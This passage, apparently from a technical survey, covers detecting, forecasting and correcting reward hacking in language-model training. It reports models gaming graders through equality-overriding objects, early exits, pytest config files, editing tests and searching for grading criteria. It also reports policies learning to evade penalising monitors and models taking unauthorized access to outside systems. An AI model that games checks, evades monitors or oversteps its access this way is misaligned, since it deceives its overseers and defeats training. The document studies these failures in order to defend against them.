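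In one flagged transcript, a feature that Anthropic labels "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for doing so, and it emptied the files instead. A feature related to guilt was active as it considered this. The second case revealed a fault in the training environment that a reward curve would not have shown, because the solution was valid. Anthropic gives no precision or recall for this procedure, so these remain examples. (Probes can also track whether a policy is beginning to predict the proxy reward, as in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which aims to forecast hacking instead of classifying responses.)

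### Counting what a detector misses

The share of responses that a detector flags is not the share that are hacks. If a detector catches a share $s$ of the hacks and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the honest responses, and a share $h$ of all responses are hacks, the share that it flags is

$$f = s\,h + a\,(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

Suppose a probe like the one for biographies flags 10% of all responses, including 5% of the honest ones. If the team assumes the probe still catches 68% of hacks, the formula gives a hacking rate of 8%. But if the probe actually catches only 30% now, the true rate is 20%.

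The drop in recall also makes growth in hacking harder to detect. When hacking rises from 1% to 5% of responses, the flagged share rises from 5.6% to 8.2% if the probe catches 68% of hacks, but only from 5.3% to 6.3% if it catches 30%. With 1,000 responses per checkpoint, sampling noise could easily hide the smaller change.

A team can measure the detector's current recall by labeling some of the responses it did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and 60 of these are hacks. The team then labels a random 100 of the other 900 and finds 16 hacks, which implies about 144 in the 900. The total is about 204, so the detector catches only about 29% of the hacks. The estimate of 144 has a standard error of about 30, which is small enough to rule out a recall of 68%. The labels need to come from a check that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses, such as changing the hint or looking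 up the facts. Reading the random sample can also reveal exploits that nobody built a detector for.

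## Forecasting an exploit before it becomes frequent

A detector can find a hack only after the policy has produced it. By then the reward is reinforcing the hack, which can grow from a few percent of responses to most of them within a few dozen steps. To get earlier warning, researchers can try to forecast hacks from previous runs, from what the policy can already infer about the reward, or from an estimate of how likely a hack is before anyone has seen it.

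### What a forecast has to deliver

A forecast needs lead time, the number of training steps between the warning and the point at which the exploit becomes frequent. Lead time depends on what counts as frequent, which the studies below set at 10%, 25% or 50% of responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the choice less arbitrary by fixing 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, finding the onset under each pair, and keeping the most common step. A researcher who picks one threshold after seeing the curves can easily add or remove 20 steps of apparent lead time. Lead time also depends on what the warning is compared with. In their stress tests, Akter and colleagues report a lead of three checkpoints over human raters, who may themselves have been late.

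A forecast must also raise few false alarms. Researchers can count false alarms only if some of their runs never develop the exploit, because a signal that rises before every hack may also rise in every healthy run. The prompt-level regression described earlier raised five false alarms for each hack it caught.

Finally, the forecast has to add something to the current hack rate, which a team with a working detector already has. Suppose hacked responses keep a constant advantage over the rest. The simple update rule behind the covariance calculations then multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor at every step, so the time left until the hack rate climbs from $h$ to $h^*$ is

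$$\frac{1}{g}\left[\log\frac{h^*}{1-h^*} - \log\frac{h}{1-h}\right]$$

with $g$ the growth in the log of the odds per step. If hacking has gone from 1% to 2% in the last ten steps, $g$ is about 0.07, and hacking should reach 25% in another 40 steps. Seeing the rise from 1% to 2% takes a few thousand responses per checkpoint, but no special method. A new warning signal has to do better than this.

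### Starting rates and earlier runs

Real runs are less regular than the formula. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden extra reward for using one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of them did |
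|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

By the formula, "copper" should have taken 1.4 times as long as "midnight", but it took 2.5 times as long, probably because most batches of 128 responses contained no "copper" at first, so the reward had nothing to reinforce. The lowest three percentages match one, two and three stories out of 640, so the order of those words is uncertain. The model still learned to exploit all of them, and even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100.

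How quickly an exploit spreads also depends on the competing task. In a second set of experiments, the secret word was always "silver", and the visible task was to follow formatting rules. When the policy had to satisfy every rule to earn any reward for the task, which it almost never did, half the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it could earn partial credit on seven rules and improve gradually, this took 77 steps. Prime Intellect also tracked the within-group variance of the secret reward. It peaked within two steps of the word's takeoff, so monitoring it can confirm that an exploit is spreading but can't provide advance warning.

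Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, reach a similar conclusion from 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. The main loophole let a policy supply its own test function, which the reward code then ran. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all affected the onset, which also varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

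Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a range of onset times by simulation. For each training prompt, their simulator stores the probability that a response is correct, a hack or neither. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities, computes advantages much as GRPO would, and shifts the probabilities on all prompts by amounts learned from real runs. A hack on one prompt can therefore make hacks on others more likely. To simulate a new run, the researchers need only responses from its starting policy.

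After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the simulator predicted the median onset of the exploit in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion, with an average error of 11.3%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. This comparison slightly favors the simulator, because splitting ten runs in half makes one half late whenever the other is early. One of the eight set-ups also contributes an error of zero to both averages, presumably because its runs never reached 50%. Without it, the simulator's error is 12.9%, which is still very good for a forecast made before the first training step.

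The forecast is a tool for choosing between training plans. It needs earlier runs with the same prompts and loophole, plus a detector for the hack. Deng and colleagues did not test updating the forecast once a run had begun.

### Three abilities that appear before hacking

Research published in June 2026 looks for warning signs in the policy itself by tracking a capability that the researchers call PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation). They trained coding models on a reward from pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, and left three ways to exploit it. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test failed, or add a configuration file that changes how pytest reports results.

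PRIME consists of three abilities:

- **Judging correctness:** whether a solution really does the task.
- **Predicting the evaluator:** whether a limited set of tests would accept the solution.
- **Identifying the gap:** how exactly a solution could pass the tests without doing the task.

The researchers measured each ability in three ways. First, two judge models scored the reasoning the policy wrote during training. Second, the researchers gave every checkpoint the same fixed set of problems and solutions, without test results, and asked one direct question per ability. The same judges scored those answers from 0 to 5, and human annotators agreed with the judges on 92% of 600 audited examples. Third, the researchers searched the policy's internal activity just before it answered for directions that predicted the scores.

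| | Direct questions | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicts the evaluator | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Identifies the gap | Step 103 | Step 96 |

Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. Even the last ability to appear did so about 60 steps earlier.

Asking the policy directly revealed more than reading its transcripts. In about a third of the cases where a direct question revealed how an exploit worked, the policy's written reasoning had not mentioned it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives another reason for caution about transcripts. It compared an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning in the lineage of OpenAI's o3, and found no clean increase in how often the model openly reasoned about pleasing the grader. According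 to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that this motive did grow, but an increase in general reasoning about being evaluated obscured it.

The internal measurements gave the earliest signal but are the least practical. The researchers fitted the directions to labels from step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A team watching its first run would not have had these directions at step 22. A team with a previous run might be able to reuse directions from it, since they still worked fairly well on kinds of exploit left out of the fitting (ROC-AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 otherwise).

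These directions seem to contribute to the hacking. Removing all three from the policy's activity cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and lowered its coding accuracy only from 61% to 59% when no evaluator was involved. Removing them also caused more ordinary failures, so it would not fix the hacking without side effects.

### Forty steps of notice

To get a single warning signal, the researchers computed the share of a fixed set of hacked solutions on which the policy's answers scored at least 4 for all three abilities. This combined score reached 0.35 around step 124, which was 40 steps before sustained hacking. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was 0.15 and about 20 steps away when it was 0.55. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive because they did not fix it in advance, but nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

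A forty-step warning is no longer than the one the formula gives to someone who notices hacking rise from 1% to 2%. The more interesting result comes from 200 checkpoints taken before sustained hacking. The table groups them by combined score and current hack rate, and each entry is the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score | Hacking now: under 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
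| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Among checkpoints with little hacking, those with a high score were hacking in 37% of responses 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The high-scoring ones even overtook low-scoring checkpoints that had been hacking in 15% to 30% of responses. This is the best evidence so far that adding a warning signal to the current hack rate can improve forecasts.

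This test may overstate how much the score adds. Checkpoints at 4% and 0.1% both count as under 5%, although the formula puts them dozens of steps apart at the growth rate in the earlier example. The high-scoring checkpoints were probably nearer 5%, and their hack rates may already have been climbing. They were probably also later in training, so the step number alone might have predicted some of the difference. A stricter test would predict future hacking from the exact current rate, its recent growth and the step number, then check whether adding the score improves the prediction.

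The experiments provide little evidence about false alarms, because a checkpoint counts as "before sustained hacking" only if sustained hacking follows. The clearest negative case is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which finished with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters finished with scores of 0.62 and 0.78 and hack rates of 48% and 65%. The scores rise with the hack rates, as they should, but one model that rarely hacks isn't enough to establish how often the signal would give a false alarm.

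The score also rose about 45 steps before the policy began giving more harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Across checkpoints, the two had a rank correlation of 0.87. Both grew during training, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison at equal hack rates.

### What happened when the reward changed

Around step 180, when 40% of responses hacked the reward and the score was 0.74, the PRIME researchers copied the checkpoint and continued training the copies on different rewards.

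The researchers trained one copy of the policy on the gold reward, which could not be exploited. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. The policy had mostly stopped using the exploits but could still explain them when asked. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps.

The original run had needed 164 steps to get there, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the retrained policy was still hacking in 3% of its responses, while the original one had to find the exploits first. It would be fairer to count the original run's steps from when it first reached 3%. Even so, 22 steps is very little time for a team that fixes a reward and later breaks it again, for example by adding a batch of badly tested problems.

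In three other copies, the researchers blocked two of the exploits and left one open. Each time, the policy switched to the open exploit, and after 60 steps it was using it in 49% to 61% of responses, depending on the exploit. The policy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its rate of using it did, so the warning is much shorter for a policy that already hacks than for one developing its first exploit.

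Only a random reward lowered the score, which fell over 70 steps to about 0.15, the level of an honest policy. Blocking all three exploits left the score at 0.73. The researchers conclude that any coherent reward preserves the capability. But random rewards may have damaged the policy's abilities in general, which would also make it worse at answering the questions.

The score measures whether the policy could exploit a gap in the reward, so it forecasts hacking only when combined with evidence that the gap is still open. During the original run, a score above 0.55 was followed by sustained hacking within about 20 steps. In the gold-reward copy, the score was above 0.7 for 80 steps but hacking stayed rare, so a monitor using only the score would have given a false alarm for that whole period. Safety training can also make hacking less frequent despite a high score. Llama 3 8B Instruct had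 the highest score of all the models compared (0.82) but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Direct questions test whether a policy could explain an exploit. In April 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, instead tried to estimate the probability that the policy would produce an exploit unprompted. Counting exploits in sampled outputs is impractical when that probability is, say, one in a million.

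Importance sampling gets around this by drawing samples from a source in which the rare event is common, and then giving each sample a weight to correct for the change. EleutherAI applied it to the opening words of the policy's reasoning. For $m$ openings $y_i$, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source writes the opening and $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy does. $E_i$ is 1 if the policy, continuing from the opening, produces an exploit, and 0 otherwise. If the source writes an opening 10% of the time and the policy writes it once in a million times, each exploit that follows it counts as only 0.00001 of an exploit.

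The source has to write openings that lead to exploits and that the policy might plausibly have written. EleutherAI's way of getting them is called reasoning interpolation:

1. Copy the policy and fine-tune the copy, called the donor, on problems paired with exploiting solutions and no reasoning.
2. Have the donor write both reasoning and solutions for these problems.
3. Take the first few words of its reasoning, and let the policy continue from there.

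The fine-tuning does not train the reasoning directly, so the donor's openings should still resemble the policy's own, and they did so more closely than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the policy gave the donor's five-word openings an average log-probability of −15.8 and then exploited 4.1% of the time. For openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were −28.8 and 0.5%.

The test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate examples of 14 kinds of exploit, and measured its use of 10 other kinds. In EleutherAI's earlier attempts with reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

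| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.00029 |
| 6 | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0030 |
| 15 | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Some late estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. A low estimate from this method therefore can't show that a run is safe.

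The formula is correct on average only if the source produces all the important routes to an exploit often enough. Suppose a policy exploits once in 10,000 responses, nearly always by following a misleading hint in the prompt after some ordinary reasoning. Once in a hundred million responses, it begins by planning to cheat. If the source's openings are all plans to cheat, the estimate will be close to one in a hundred million, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. The source rarely writes one of the missing openings, but when it does, that opening gets an enormous weight. The estimates are therefore usually too low and sometimes far too high.

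Newer estimators do better on models that are not changing. Yang and colleagues adjust the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common, and limit the adjustment when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, though with small models. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) blends a model with a less safe version of itself, measures failures in the blends where they are common, and extrapolates to the original model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs only one such blend, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. In its tests, weighting samples worked well when a failure could take only one form, but was sometimes far off when it could take several, as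 exploits in a real training run probably can.

### Sixteen cases and a perfect score

Although EleutherAI's estimates were wrong, their trend was informative. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%, which it did in 6 of 16 cases. The ROC-AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three, the last of which was around step 14. With openings from a donor of a different model family, it was 0.82, and with openings written by Claude, the predictions were no better than chance.

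EleutherAI itself considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary mathematics and programming data, so the method mostly had to tell a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. A team monitoring a run has to predict which exploits will emerge in that run. Only the other two negative cases resemble that problem, because they came from the model that learned the other six exploits. A random ordering of that model's eight cases would rank both negatives last one time in 28, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

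The published comparison also leaves out the simplest baseline, the trend in the measured exploit rate. That rate had already risen from 0.03% to 0.45% by checkpoint 15. Importance sampling might have an advantage for the four kinds of exploit that never appeared in the samples before checkpoint 25, but EleutherAI does not report the predictions for those separately.

### Whether early exploits are accidents

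| | PRIME | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning on flawed tests | Supervised fine-tuning on exploits |
| Warning signal | Answers about fixed hacked solutions | Trend in the estimated exploit rate |
| "Frequent" | 25% of responses, twice in a row | 10% of responses at any point |
| Notice | About 40 steps | Roughly 30 to 60 steps, going by the average rate |
| Adds to the current hack rate | Yes, within broad bands | Not tested |

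The PRIME researchers and EleutherAI seem to disagree about whether recognizing an exploit comes before using it. The PRIME researchers found that policies could recognize an exploit long before they used it often. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass", and at first found few.

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | With no exploit-related words | Measured exploit rate |
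|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 6.6% |

EleutherAI says the early exploits looked accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in code that contained an exploit. This would also explain the low estimates, because the donor's openings contained a plan for the exploit from the start.

Most of the disagreement disappears when results are compared by stage of training. EleutherAI's accidental exploits occurred when fewer than 1% of responses were exploits. By checkpoint 44, the policy reasoned explicitly about most of its exploits, while the average exploit rate was still below 10%. So in this experiment, too, recognition came before frequent hacking. The PRIME policy also began by treating hacks as honest work. At step 40, in its reasoning about hacked solutions, it defended them as correct in 82% of cases and admitted that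 they failed the task in 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. Both sets of results are consistent with a policy first finding exploits by accident, then becoming able to recognize them, and only then using them often.

The measurements also differ in what they can detect. A policy may be able to explain an exploit when asked but never mention it while writing code, as the missing third of the PRIME transcripts suggests. EleutherAI's word search would miss a plan written in neutral language. EleutherAI also disguised its hints as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could follow one because it looked like part of the user's request.

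The type of training could still matter. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model toward solutions that exploit the reward, whether or not its own reasoning would have led there. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only hacks the policy itself produces, along with the reasoning that led to them. This should favor deliberate exploits if deliberate attempts succeed more often, but it would equally reinforce harmless reasoning that came before an accidental hack.

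*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can lead to different exploits. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could also edit the puzzle or its test. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks, and several began hacking within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning. A model that had found its exploit through reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number, while one that had seen hacks in fine-tuning nearly always disabled the test. Since most real models go through both kinds of training, a team should search its fine-tuning data for exploits before deciding which ones to watch for.

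Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same policy. A useful experiment would ask a policy the PRIME questions during reinforcement learning and also collect its first few dozen hacks, to see whether the policy could already explain them.

### Exploits nobody has listed

Both methods depend on knowing the exploit in advance. The PRIME questions cover a fixed set of solutions known to fool the tests. EleutherAI's donor learned from examples of the same kinds of exploit the researchers then tried to predict. If a policy found a new exploit, the combined score could stay low and the estimated rate flat while the policy used it more and more often.

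EleutherAI has proposed adding easily hacked problems, called canaries, to the evaluation set. If hacking is a general tendency, a policy that starts to hack these may be about to hack elsewhere too. How well this works probably depends on the model. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS-20b used unfamiliar ones in about 25% of cases without any encouragement, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%, so canaries could easily give no warning in a Qwen run. Any warning could also come very shortly before an exploit becomes frequent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three finished frontier models played ten word games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once they almost always used it again, with no training in between.

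Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by an interpretability company in 2025, describes a method that needs no examples. A language model chooses each word from a list of scores called logits. The method compares the logits before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

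Sampling from the amplified logits gives a rough preview of a policy that has moved further in the same direction. Goodfire tried this on a small model that refused a harmful request before reinforcement learning and complied about once in 100 attempts afterward. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version, with $\alpha$ set to 20, complied once in 25 attempts.

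This was a single prompt, and the behavior was not an exploit of the reward. The method also exaggerates behaviors by design, so it can't measure how common a behavior is or predict when it will become frequent. A person or a judge model still has to read the samples and recognize that something is wrong. But reading a few hundred amplified responses to training prompts takes little effort, and any exploit they contain can be added to the fixed solutions for the direct questions or to the donor's training examples.

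## Checking an alarm and changing the run

An early warning comes while exploits are still rare, which is also when a detector is most often wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. If 200 of 10,000 responses are hacks, it flags 160 of those and 490 honest ones, so only about 25% of its flags are right. If 2,000 are hacks, it flags 1,600 hacks and 400 honest responses, and 80% of its flags are right. In general,

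$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h + a\,(1-h)}$$

where $s$, $a$ and $h$ are again the detector's recall, its false-positive rate and the share of responses that are hacks. A team can trade $s$ against $a$ by moving the detector's threshold, but $h$ depends on the policy.

### Setting the threshold

When only 2% of responses are hacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4% with no loss of recall for 80% of flags to be right, but a stricter threshold usually lowers recall. A rate of 0.4% is also hard to measure, since 1,000 honest responses would produce only about four false flags, give or take two.

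That much strictness matters when a flag changes the reward, but a mistaken flag that only sends a response to a reader wastes a few minutes of the reader's time. Wong and colleagues set their monitors to a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. They found their judge model hard to calibrate without examples from the training task itself, so they used those.

An alarm for the whole run can sound when the number of flags at a checkpoint reaches a threshold. With 1,000 responses per checkpoint, the detector above should raise about 50 false flags at each checkpoint of a healthy run, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, a healthy run with 40 checkpoints has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. At three standard deviations, or 71 flags, the chance is about 5%, but the expected count doesn't reach 71 until the hack rate is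 about 2.8%.

These figures assume that flags are independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so real counts vary more, and measuring the variation in a run without the loophole is safer. The false-positive rate can also change as the policy's style changes, so someone has to label recent honest responses from time to time.

### Why one run is not enough

Chance affects whether and when a policy finds an exploit, so Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setting with different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data. They counted a run as hacking if exploiting responses outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct responses fell below half its starting value.

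A few yes-or-no results are weak evidence that a fix works reliably. If a fix works in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% confidence limit). If it works in ten out of ten, the limit falls to 26%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole and caused no significant increase in hacking, though it warned that results varied across runs. In the later experiments, most runs with a simple penalty ended up hacking.

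For the same reason, a clean rerun from the start doesn't prove that an alarm was false. The new run may not have found the exploit yet. A better test starts from the checkpoint that triggered the alarm.

### Confirming an alarm

The confirming tests below start with the cheapest, so a team can stop as soon as one of them explains the alarm.

The team should first read some flagged responses. Twenty are enough to start, since about five would be real hacks if the detector's precision were 25%, and about 16 if it were 80%. Reading unflagged responses to the same prompts also helps, because the supposed hack may be something the policy does everywhere. Readers can also wrongly dismiss a real hack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments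 in training for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Next, the team should rescore the responses with a gold reference and compare flagged and unflagged responses to the same prompts. Suppose the flagged responses average 1.2 on the standardized proxy and 0.1 on gold, while the others average 0.4 and 0.3. Rent (proxy minus gold) is then 1.1 for the flagged responses and 0.1 for the rest, so the detector has found something the proxy scores too highly. If rent is equally high in both groups, the problem is real but the detector is flagging the wrong responses. If gold is as high as the proxy in the flagged group, the alarm was probably false.

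To find out what earned the reward, which a gold reference doesn't show, the team removes the suspected cause and scores the same responses again. This means deleting the feature or repairing the loophole in the checker. Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle environment described earlier, makes this easy because a policy can cheat only by editing the puzzle or its test. Running its answer against untouched copies of both shows whether the edit earned the reward. The reward should fall for the flagged responses and hold steady for the honest ones. If it falls for both, the repaired checker may be rejecting good responses.

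The test that takes the most compute is to branch the run. The team copies the checkpoint and trains some copies on the original reward and others on the repaired one, with the same prompts and seeds. Hacking should keep growing under the original reward and shrink under the repaired one. If it grows under both, the repair didn't fix the cause. The team also compares gold scores, because a repair that stops hacking may also stop learning. A short branch can't establish the long-run effect, since the early ranking of reward-model edits reversed later in training in the experiments described above.

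### Choosing a response

| Response | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the reward | Knowing the loophole or feature | The policy turns to another gap |
| Remove the environment | Knowing where the hack earns reward | Useful practice is lost, and the habit may remain |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A copy from before the hack spread | The hack returns unless the cause is gone |
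| Penalize flagged responses | A detector that misses very little | The detector stops tracking the hack |
| Confine what flagged responses teach | Extra parameters, added beforehand | Some useful learning is lost too |

Repairing the reward is the natural first choice because it removes the incentive to hack and leaves the detector independent, but it doesn't erase what the policy has learned. In the PRIME experiments, hacking returned within 22 steps when the researchers restored a flawed reward after a period of training on the gold reward.

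Removing the environment makes sense when a repair would take too long or when the task can't be solved honestly. A rollback is worthwhile when the behavior has spread to tasks that never rewarded it, since repairing one environment does little to change what the policy does in others. A rollback should nearly always be combined with a repair or a removal.

Developers can also act before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hacked solution from the data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero, and about 78% of answers were truly correct by the end, the best result of any method they tried. Filtering required an exact check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed dataset. It can't help with an exploit that the policy discovers later, as two of their eight models did without any fine-tuning.

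### Repairs, rollbacks and pauses in 2026

Anthropic reports that a training alarm led it to discard three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again. The model was already writing the notes outside the environments where it had learned to, so a rollback was probably the better choice.

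By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged over 10% of the environments, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed and passed a new review. If a tenth of environments are faulty, 64% of the flags from the detector at the start of this section are correct, so a reviewer who assumes that most flags are false will miss many faults.

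The pauses that summer had a different cause. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

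OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI then added. The system alerts safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concerning action, and it pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. With an automatic pause, nobody has to argue for stopping while the run continues. False alarms also become more disruptive because they can trigger a pause, so the alarm threshold matters more.

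Anthropic also tested the effect of keeping flawed environments in training. It trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Training on 80 hackable environments is much more extreme than leaving one in a normal mix, but the result is a good reason to remove an environment even when its exploit looks harmless.

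### When a penalty is enough

Suppose a hack earns $R$ if the detector misses it and $P$ if the detector catches it, while an honest attempt earns $V$ on average. Hacking stops paying once recall exceeds

$$s > \frac{R - V}{R - P}$$

If a pass gets a reward of 1 and anything else, including a detected hack, gets 0, a detector needs 65% recall to make hacking no more rewarding than honest attempts for a policy that solves 35% of problems. If the policy solves only 10%, the detector needs 90% recall. Adding easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that it did, with or without a monitor.

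A larger penalty lowers the recall required. With $P = -1$, the first policy needs a detector with only about 33% recall. But the penalty also applies to honest responses that the detector wrongly flags, which lowers $V$. Wong and colleagues found that strong or frequent interventions suppressed hacking better but also made the policy more likely to learn to evade the monitor, because the monitor then dominated the reward.

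The formula also assumes that recall stays fixed, which is reasonable if the detector is nearly exact. It was for Khalifa and colleagues in Countdown-Code, where comparing the returned files with the originals exposes every hack. They gave a hacked pass a reward of $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties kept hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve, even though a hack earned more than a wrong answer at every setting. Instructions that forbade editing the tests reduced hacking faster but did much more damage to true accuracy, which fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one.

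Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzles with a monitor that could detect only one of three kinds of hack. When detected hacks were penalized, Qwen3-8B completely stopped using that kind but used another in about 26% of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Developers relying on this monitor would have seen no hacks, and they would have picked the penalized model if they chose among the baselines by proxy reward and detected hacks.

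Wong and colleagues saw similar failures with more realistic monitors. On programming problems, they penalized responses flagged by either a probe or a language-model judge, but the policy still ended up hacking in most runs. With the judge, the policy finished slightly better at programming than it started, but far worse than a policy trained without the loophole. With the probe, it finished slightly worse than it started.

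They also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the realistic monitors or better, even when the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. A real detector tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, which the model can learn, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. This helps explain why accuracy before training was so poor at predicting how well a monitor would work.

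Better monitors helped to some extent. More capable judges lost less accuracy over training, although letting the judge reason first helped one model and hurt another. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs prevented hacking when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but there its scores drifted 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the trained policy's internal activity than on the original model's. A team that uses a probe as a penalty should track this difference, because the probe can be failing even when hacking rates are low. In some cases, improved designs returned hacking in the medical chat and biography tasks to its level before training.

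### When a signal stops tracking the behavior

Once a signal is part of the reward, training favors whatever keeps the signal low. The signal can fall because the model hacks less or because the signal no longer tracks hacking.

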